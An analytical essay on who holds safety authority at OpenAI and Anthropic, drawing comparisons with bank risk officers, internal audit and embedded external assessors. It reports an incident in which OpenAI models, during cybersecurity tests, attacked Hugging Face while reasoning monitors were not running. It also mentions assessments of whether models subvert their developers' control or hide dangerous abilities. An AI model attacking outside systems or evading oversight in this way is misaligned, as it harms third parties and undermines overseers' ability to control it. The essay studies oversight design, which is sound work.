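Suppose OpenAI's staff find that a new model gives hackers far more help than the last one. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, their results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees chosen by company leaders. According to Not For Private Gain, this group is responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. But the group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model, though the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still halt the release.

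OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that the holder would run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions. The post was in the Safety Systems department, so its holder would presumably report to that department's head and not to the board.

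Responsibility for preparedness at OpenAI has changed hands often. The company reassigned Aleksander Madry, an earlier head of preparedness, in mid-2024. Two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, then oversaw the work until Weng left the company and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was punishing any of them, but officers whom management can reassign at any time have little protection if they oppose a launch.

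In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Its statement did not mention a head of preparedness. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks.

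Dividing the work by subject means that a specialist handles each risk, but there may be nobody below Jain who sees all the results. If a model is fairly good at both hacking and AI research, someone who saw both sets of tests might be more worried than either specialist.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is vaguer about who decides. It allows the company to deploy a model if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not name the person who makes that decision. Staff must document why the risk is acceptable, drawing where appropriate on any advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework.

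The head of preparedness, the head of Safety Systems and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the May framework, but the legal department runs the process. The SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the EU code, receive material changes "for oversight". That wording gives neither body a clear right to reject a change.

Safety incidents follow another route. Employees can report them internally, and OpenAI's incident response plan then sets out how staff judge their severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The published description of the plan gives no deadline for telling the SSC. The plan also cannot help if nobody receives a warning. OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it has acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations" that led to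 the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI has since begun to change its rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was coming. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. Earlier reviews would give staff more chances to raise concerns, but their value depends on whether the reviewer can refuse approval.

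### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has given its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, more formal authority than OpenAI's head of preparedness appears to have. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, staff wrote up their tests of a new model in a capability report. The report went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together made the final decision. On a plain reading, both had to agree, so the officer could block a release by refusing.

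Jared Kaplan took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder of Anthropic who was then its chief technology officer. Kaplan is also the company's chief science officer, so he judges the safety of models that come from research he helps lead.

As a co-founder with a large shareholding and a vote in the Founder LLC, Kaplan would still be rich and influential if he lost the post, so he is better placed than an ordinary employee to resist Amodei, the chief executive. But his shares also mean that a long delay to a major model could cost him far more than it would cost an ordinary employee, which leaves him badly placed to resist commercial pressure that all the founders share.

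Under the May 2025 policy, if Amodei and Kaplan decided to deploy a model, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. They did not need either body's approval. Changes to the policy itself needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

Kaplan also had to tell the board promptly about any breach of the policy that posed a material risk of catastrophe, and to update it regularly on other substantial breaches and on overall trends. The original 2023 policy had required a report to the board and the Trust every quarter. Regular reports make it easier to mention a problem while it is small, although the officer still had to judge which breaches were substantial.

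Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to members of the board. The process covered only breaches, so employees who thought a decision was reckless but within the rules would have had to persuade Kaplan or Amodei.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this version with a third, which dropped the commitment to pause training whenever safeguards fell short and relied more on regular public risk reports. Anthropic wanted more flexibility, but the change probably weakened the officer, who can no longer tell the chief executive that the policy requires a pause and has to convince him that the risk is too high.

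### What banks do differently

American bank regulators have tried to protect officers who may have to contradict the chief executive. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires a bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which must receive the officer's reports at least quarterly. The officer's pay must also be consistent with giving an objective assessment of the company's risks.

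The Federal Reserve's rule leaves open who can dismiss the officer. In 2014, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines calling for a large bank's board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive. The guidelines also called for that executive to have unrestricted access to the board.

| Question | OpenAI's head of preparedness | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief risk officer of a large US bank |
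|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the officer? | Company management | The policy does not say; Anthropic has chosen co-founders | The bank, with board approval under the 2014 guidelines |
| Who sets the pay? | Company management; the package includes equity | The policy does not say; Kaplan has a founder's stake | The bank, within the Federal Reserve's rule on incentives |
| Who can dismiss the officer? | Company management | The policy does not say | The bank, with board approval under the 2014 guidelines |
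| Can the officer reach the board without management? | No published right | Yes, to report substantial breaches and trends | Yes, through the risk committee |
| Can the officer stop a release? | No, but the officer can call for restrictions | Apparently yes under the May 2025 policy, by refusing to agree | Federal rules give no veto over individual deals |

The bank officer has secure access to the board but no legal veto, while Anthropic's officer had something close to a veto but little visible protection from dismissal. It is hard to say which matters more, because an officer who fears dismissal may never use a veto, and a protected officer cannot stop anything if the board ignores them.

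OpenAI could adopt the bank arrangement fairly easily because it already has the SSC. Jain could report to the committee as well as to management, and the company could promise not to dismiss the head of safety without the committee's consent. The main risk is that product managers would tell Jain less, just as chief executives may tell a strict board less. Studies of bank risk officers offer some evidence on whether the benefits outweigh this risk.

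### What Europe and California require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, divides responsibility much as a bank does. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter separates four kinds of responsibility for severe, large-scale risks.

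| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks from particular models or activities | Executives such as the head of research or of products |
| Supporting and monitoring risk management | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run the activities that create the risk |
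| Checking that risk management works | Someone such as the head of internal audit, who gives assurance to the board or another independent body |

The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power for the job. Many company frameworks barely mention such resources.

A chief science officer would be an awkward choice to monitor risk, because the code gives research as an example of an activity that the monitor must not run. Anthropic could comply by giving the monitoring job to someone other than Kaplan, but then the independent monitor would not be the person with the power to refuse a release.

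OpenAI has assigned oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland. A parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, so this board may find it hard to resist the parent's decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names no executive for the other three roles. OpenAI describes it as a public summary of a fuller document, which may name the executives.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that describes their internal governance, but it does not require them to have a risk officer or to give one any particular powers. Its rules on how employees can raise concerns are much more specific. Developers must let staff who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. Developers must also share the reports and their responses with their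 officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

This lets an employee's warning reach the board even if every manager in between dislikes it. The law also forbids retaliation. But a quarterly deadline is slow. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests on 27 June 2026, and the models attacked Hugging Face in July. A report to the directors at the end of September would have come too late to prevent the attack.

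### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2023 that frontier AI developers set up internal audit functions, as most large listed companies have. His paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, uses the standard three-lines model. The first line is the managers who build and sell products. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who support and challenge those managers. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of to senior management.

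Schuett argues that auditors could find ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. At OpenAI, an auditor could pick a recent model and trace its approval backwards, checking whether staff ran the required tests, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the chief executive followed the advice, and what the SSC heard. Such an audit could have settled within weeks the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo went through OpenAI's deployment safety board in 2023.

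Auditors are also good at noticing routine failures. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and update it if necessary, but the version in force in September 2026 was 17 months old. Not For Private Gain also found that the framework set no safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. The company then designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without having added them. An auditor with a checklist would probably have raised both problems with the SSC long before September.

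However, auditors usually check whether people followed the process, and the process itself may be poor. An auditor might confirm that the Safety Advisory Group met and made a recommendation but be unable to tell whether the recommendation was sensible. AI companies would need auditors who understand model evaluations, and most people with that knowledge are already running the evaluations or building the models. Auditors are also employees who may own shares and hope for promotion, so the board would have to control their pay and dismissal for the reporting line to give them much independence.

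Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). An annual audit could complement an internal oversight function, but it would come too late to affect most launches.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Outside experts can also work within a company for a time. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Nuclear plants, banks and food factories have long had similar on-site inspections. In March 2026, an employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

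METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had more difficulty during a later six-day visit to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

In September, after the attack, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Later that month the company set out principles for their work, including time for it to fix problems before the evaluators published them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

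On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. Most of the details come from the assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

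| Issue | Terms of the pilots | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides | The same access as employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Length | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Continuous |
| Disputes | Transluce can go to executives and then the SSC, or to the SSC directly | Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body |
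| Redactions | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | A narrow right to remove sensitive information |
| Public reports | Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Detailed reports at least every quarter |

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

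The limits on conversations with employees may do the most harm. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Some check on hearsay is reasonable, given how much trouble second-hand claims caused OpenAI's board in 2023. But employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to raise a concern if the company must be told before they can discuss it.

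The assessors also differ in their independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and other practical costs, but OpenAI can screen the people Transluce sends. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will mainly provide findings to OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Such work may well improve OpenAI's models but does little to check management.

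The most valuable of the published terms is that the SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal models that Transluce cannot discuss in public. This would give the committee's part-time members an outside analysis that OpenAI's managers had not edited, although OpenAI decides which models and tests Transluce can examine. The Hugging Face attack involved models that OpenAI had not released, so the committee may be the only body outside management that learns what Transluce finds about dangers like that one.

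Directors still have to act on what they read. Before the pilots began, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessments might achieve little if their findings had little influence on decisions. None of the published terms requires OpenAI to delay a release because of a bad report. Charnock and colleagues say a developer should publish which recommendations it will adopt and then report its progress, which would at least make inaction visible.

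In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

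OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Meinke spoke out less than three weeks after the pilot was announced. An ordinary risk officer who publicly criticised the company like this might lose their job. Speaking out does not get Apollo the missing data, but the SSC could ask OpenAI to provide it. A public account of the committee's decision would show whether assessors gain anything by going above management.

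## Do independence and reporting lines predict better outcomes?

During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, shares in banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did much better than those in banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. This is the most direct statistical evidence on reporting lines, but it comes from only 13 banks. Larger studies of risk managers' power and directors' independence have had conflicting results, partly because cautious companies may choose stronger oversight in the first place.

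### Reporting lines in the financial crisis

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, recorded how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 and tracked their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank's shares lost 38% of their value. The researchers could establish reporting lines for only 85 of the banks. Most of these 85 were large, and their shares lost an average of 26%.

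The table compares the banks in the two small groups with the other 72. The ranges come from several statistical models, which control for different combinations of features such as size, capital and lending.

| Risk officer reported to | Banks | Difference in share return | Difference in return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 to 33 percentage points higher | 7 to 10 points higher |
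| The chief executive | 6 | 28 to 37 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

These differences are large enough that an extra 24 points would have cancelled nearly all of the average loss. But with groups this small, one or two unusual banks could change the result. Caution might also lead a bank both to give its risk officer access to the board and to avoid risky mortgages, in which case the reporting line would be a sign of caution and not the reason the bank did well.

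Aebi and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by measuring governance before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines. The result also held when they controlled for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis. However, they found no valid instrument, meaning something that changed banks' reporting lines without otherwise affecting their performance. The comparison would also be hard to repeat today, because risk officers at large American banks must now report to both the chief executive and the board.

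Other formal features did less well. Having a risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference to share returns. Banks with a risk committee did worse in several of the models unless the committee met often. The average committee met about four times a year, but the estimates imply that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank to do as well as a similar bank without one.

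### An index of risk managers' strength

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They used the banks' annual filings back to 1994 to build an index from six features.

| Feature | What raises a bank's score |
|---|---|
| Presence | One official is responsible for risk across the whole company |
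| Rank | That official is an executive officer |
| Top pay | The official is among the five highest-paid executives |
| Relative pay | The official's pay, without shares and options, is high compared with the chief executive's total pay |
| Committee experience | At least one independent member of the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance |
| Committee activity | The committee meets more often than the average bank's |

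The researchers set the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the features that captures as much as possible of the variation between banks. This avoids arbitrary choices, but the weights reflect how the features vary together, not how much each one reduces risk. Many of the pay figures are also estimates, because companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was one of them in only about a fifth of cases.

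Ellul and Yerramilli's main index leaves out the reporting line. The results were similar when they added whether the bank's main management-level risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

They focused mainly on tail risk, the danger of very large losses, which they measured as a bank's average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. From 1995 to 2010, that fall averaged 4.7%. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, it was 13.2% lower. Reductions of that size bring the average fall from 4.7% down to about 4.4% or 4.1%, a real but modest improvement.

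Individual banks' scores only partly matched how they fared in the crisis. The average bank scored about 0.67 in 2005 and 2006. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 and Wells Fargo 1.27, while Citigroup scored only 0.48. But Wachovia, which had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008, scored above average, at 0.83.

Ellul and Yerramilli considered that a bank's culture might determine both its risks and its risk management. Banks that suffered badly in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, which suggests that culture changes slowly. To account for culture, they predicted each bank's risk management index from how much other banks of a similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000. Higher scores still went with lower tail risk. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, though banks of similar size also share regulators and competitors, which could affect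 their risks in other ways.

When the researchers split the index into the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee, neither part alone predicted changes in a bank's tail risk over time, so the study does not show which feature a company should copy.

The index measures an officer's standing in the company much better than the officer's separation from the business. Anthropic would probably score higher on an AI version of the index for having a Responsible Scaling Officer as senior as Jared Kaplan, but the score would not reflect the conflict with his research role.

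### When the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to separate the effect of oversight from other differences between banks, because it forced some banks to change their oversight while others already complied. The law required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well.

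Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, studied 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. They compared changes in risk between banks that had to change and banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above and just below each threshold, since banks with $9 billion and $11 billion in assets are otherwise much alike.

Neither method showed that a risk committee or a risk officer reduced risk. One gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. The published version of the paper, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also found no evidence of a causal effect.

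This result does not refute the two earlier studies. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had a risk officer, not how powerful the officer was, and they could not tell from the filings whether the officer reported directly to the board's committee. Banks that appointed a risk officer only when the law required it may also have been the least willing to listen to that officer. Risk fell after the law passed, but the many other rules introduced at the time may have caused the fall.

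Hiring a risk officer might not make a bank safer, for at least two reasons. The first is moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took on more risk through derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer and attributed the increase to moral licensing. The second is that a bank that measures its risks better may sensibly decide to take more of them. An AI company with good monitoring might likewise release a model that it would otherwise have held back. That could be reasonable for the company and still leave the public worse off.

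Banks' annual reports used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues. Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, noted in a summary of the study that the legal mandate had not caused this apparent increase in attention. Similarly, a longer safety framework from an AI company is weak evidence of safer decisions.

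### Independent directors and company performance

The evidence that outside directors improve company performance is weaker than reformers hope. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) call these directors "the great hope of corporate governance reformers", who expect them to stand up to the chief executive. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, challenged the common belief that American companies do better when almost all their directors are independent. Aebi and colleagues cite the version published in 2002 as finding no significant relation between the share of outside directors and a company's value.

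Independence could still improve outcomes even if it is not correlated with better ones. A company in trouble may add independent directors to reassure its investors. Independence would then be most common where performance was already poor, which could hide any benefit.

Later data partly reversed the finding. Using data from 1998 to 2007, Bhagat and Bolton (2013) found in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* that more independent boards were associated with worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, and new stock exchange rules had changed the makeup and duties of boards. The relationship between board independence and performance can apparently change with the rules, so a correlation from one period may not hold in the next.

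Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the new rules to test how outside directors affect company performance. The rules forced some companies to add outside directors whether or not they were doing badly, which removes much of the problem with the earlier studies. When companies added outsiders, performance improved if information about the company was easy to acquire and got worse if it was hard to acquire.

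This is probably the most useful finding for AI companies, and it fits the economic models in which an uninformed overseer has little real authority. An outsider can learn a lot about a supermarket chain by visiting its shops and reading its accounts, but will find it much harder to tell whether an AI model has hidden a dangerous ability during a test. Adding independent directors to an AI company may therefore achieve little, or even do harm, unless the company also becomes easier to understand.

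Duchin and colleagues, however, measured company performance, not product safety. A cautious outside director who did not fully understand a model might delay its launch for months. This kind of study would count the delay against the director even if it prevented an accident.

Companies can also raise their official percentage of independent directors without changing who sits on the board. Bowen and Taillard (2025) explain that companies could meet the exchanges' 2002 rules either by replacing directors or by reclassifying existing ones. For example, a former employee could count as independent three years after leaving. OpenAI's commercial company has similar freedom because its board decides which of its own members are independent.

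### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen measured independence differently, using the share of directors who had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Their theory was that directors feel some loyalty to the chief executive who was in charge when they were appointed. As that share rose, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance. The chief executive's pay also rose without becoming more closely tied to results, and the company invested more.

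Coles and colleagues found that having independent directors who were already on the board when the chief executive arrived predicted close supervision better than having independent directors in general. They concluded that some independent directors are not effective monitors. Successful chief executives keep their jobs longer and so outlast more of their directors, which makes research like this harder to interpret, because a board may seem loyal when it has no reason to dismiss the chief executive.

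The measure works badly at companies run or controlled by their founders. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic from the start, so almost every director counts as co-opted, including those elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Alphabet, three independent directors joined in 2004 or earlier, before Sundar Pichai became chief executive, so they would not count as co-opted. Yet they need the support of Larry Page and Sergey Brin to stay on the board. Helen Toner would count as co-opted because she joined OpenAI's board in 2021, two years after Sam Altman became chief executive, but she voted to dismiss him.

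At AI companies, it makes more sense to ask who can remove a director than who was in charge when the director joined. Coles and colleagues' finding still supports the general worry about directors who owe their seats to the person they supervise.

### Bank boards that served shareholders

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, studied why some large banks around the world performed better than others between July 2007 and December 2008. They measured board quality with the Corporate Governance Quotient, a commercial score that rates how well a board is set up to serve shareholders. According to Aebi and colleagues, Beltratti and Stulz used the score for 98 banks.

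Banks with better governance scores did worse during the credit crisis. The journal abstract of *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012) reports that these banks had been no less risky before the crisis and cut their lending more during it. In slides on the research, Stulz (2012) added that banks with shareholder-friendly boards had been closer to default in 2006. He saw no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take fewer risks.

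This makes sense if the board is serving shareholders, who keep the profits when a risky strategy succeeds but lose only what they invested if the bank fails. Depositors, lenders or taxpayers may bear the remaining losses. Beltratti and Stulz suggested that boards had pushed banks to take risks that looked good for shareholders at the time but turned out badly.

A board could therefore be fully independent of an AI company's managers and still press them to release models faster. This is a good argument for OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, and for Anthropic's decision to let people without shares elect most of its board. It is also a reason to be careful with measures designed for investors. Bhagat and Bolton proposed judging boards by the dollar value of the shares their directors own, and Anthropic's trustees would score zero on that measure.

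Share returns can even make a safer decision look like a failure. Aebi and colleagues describe a study by Erkens, Hung and Matos of 296 financial companies in 30 countries. Companies with more independent boards had worse share returns in the crisis, partly because they raised more capital. The new capital moved value from existing shareholders to lenders, but a bank with more capital is less likely to collapse.

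Aebi and colleagues also describe a study of about 300 American banks, by Cornett, McNutt and Tehranian, which found that banks with more independent boards did better in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues' own sample was also American, but they found either no relation or a negative one, so differences between countries cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

### Scores for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts grade the leading companies. The summer 2025 edition graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-.

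One of the six areas was governance and accountability, with indicators on companies' legal structures and whistleblower policies. These indicators are mostly facts about documents. Another area used safety benchmarks, which test models' behavior but not directors'. The overall grade combines these areas, so a good grade does not show that a company's board could stop a launch.

The 2025 scoring of 12 providers' safety frameworks relied even more on documents. Such scores can give credit for a ceremonial committee, and they can also miss a real power. For example, anyone who scored only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in September 2026 would have underrated the Safety and Security Committee, because the framework left out the committee's power to halt a release.

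Relying on company documents is not a fatal weakness, since Ellul and Yerramilli's index did so too. But they could check their index against thousands of days of share prices to see whether higher scores went with smaller losses. AI companies have not yet had enough serious accidents to show whether those graded C+ are safer than those graded D.

Indicators of conduct would help, such as how often an oversight committee met, how long before a launch it received the test results, and whether the company finished the tests it had promised. Most of this information is private, so an index that gave credit only for conduct would also measure companies' willingness to disclose it.

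### How much carries over to AI companies

There are too few leading AI companies to repeat the bank studies. Suppose that strong oversight halves the yearly chance of a serious accident, from 4% to 2% (the numbers are invented). If we watched five companies with weak oversight and five with strong oversight for ten years, we would expect two accidents in the first group and one in the second. There would still be about a 39% chance that the second group had at least as many accidents as the first.

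That calculation also assumes that accidents at different companies are unrelated and that the companies stay the same for a decade. Neither assumption is realistic, since several companies could make the same mistake with the same training method, and both OpenAI and Anthropic changed important parts of their oversight within a single year.

Researchers could instead study smaller failures, such as models that escape their test environments or launches that go ahead before testing is finished. Bank researchers similarly used bad days for a bank's shares as a substitute for bank failures. But share prices are public, whereas companies often find and report their own safety failures. A company with a strong risk officer may find more of them and so look worse. Researchers would need outside assessors to look for the same failures in the same way at every company.

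Even then, small failures might be a poor guide to catastrophes. A bank's worst 12 days in an ordinary year give some indication of how it would cope in a crisis, but the losses of 2008 surprised many banks that had seemed safe. Similarly, a company could be very good at stopping its chatbot from giving harmful advice but not know how to contain a model that was trying to escape.

The studies of reporting lines and of how hard it is for outside directors to get information about a company apply best to AI companies, because AI companies have the same problems. Risk officers at both banks and AI companies have to give unwelcome news to people who want to grow the business, and outside directors at both struggle to understand complicated products. But a 24-point difference among 85 banks in one crisis gives no basis for predicting how much safer OpenAI would be if its head of safety reported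 to the Safety and Security Committee.

The change would still be easy to try. OpenAI could record which concerns reached the committee in the year before and the year after the new reporting line, and an outside assessor could check whether any had been left out. One company's experience would not be conclusive, but it would test the reporting line itself, which the Dodd-Frank study could not do.
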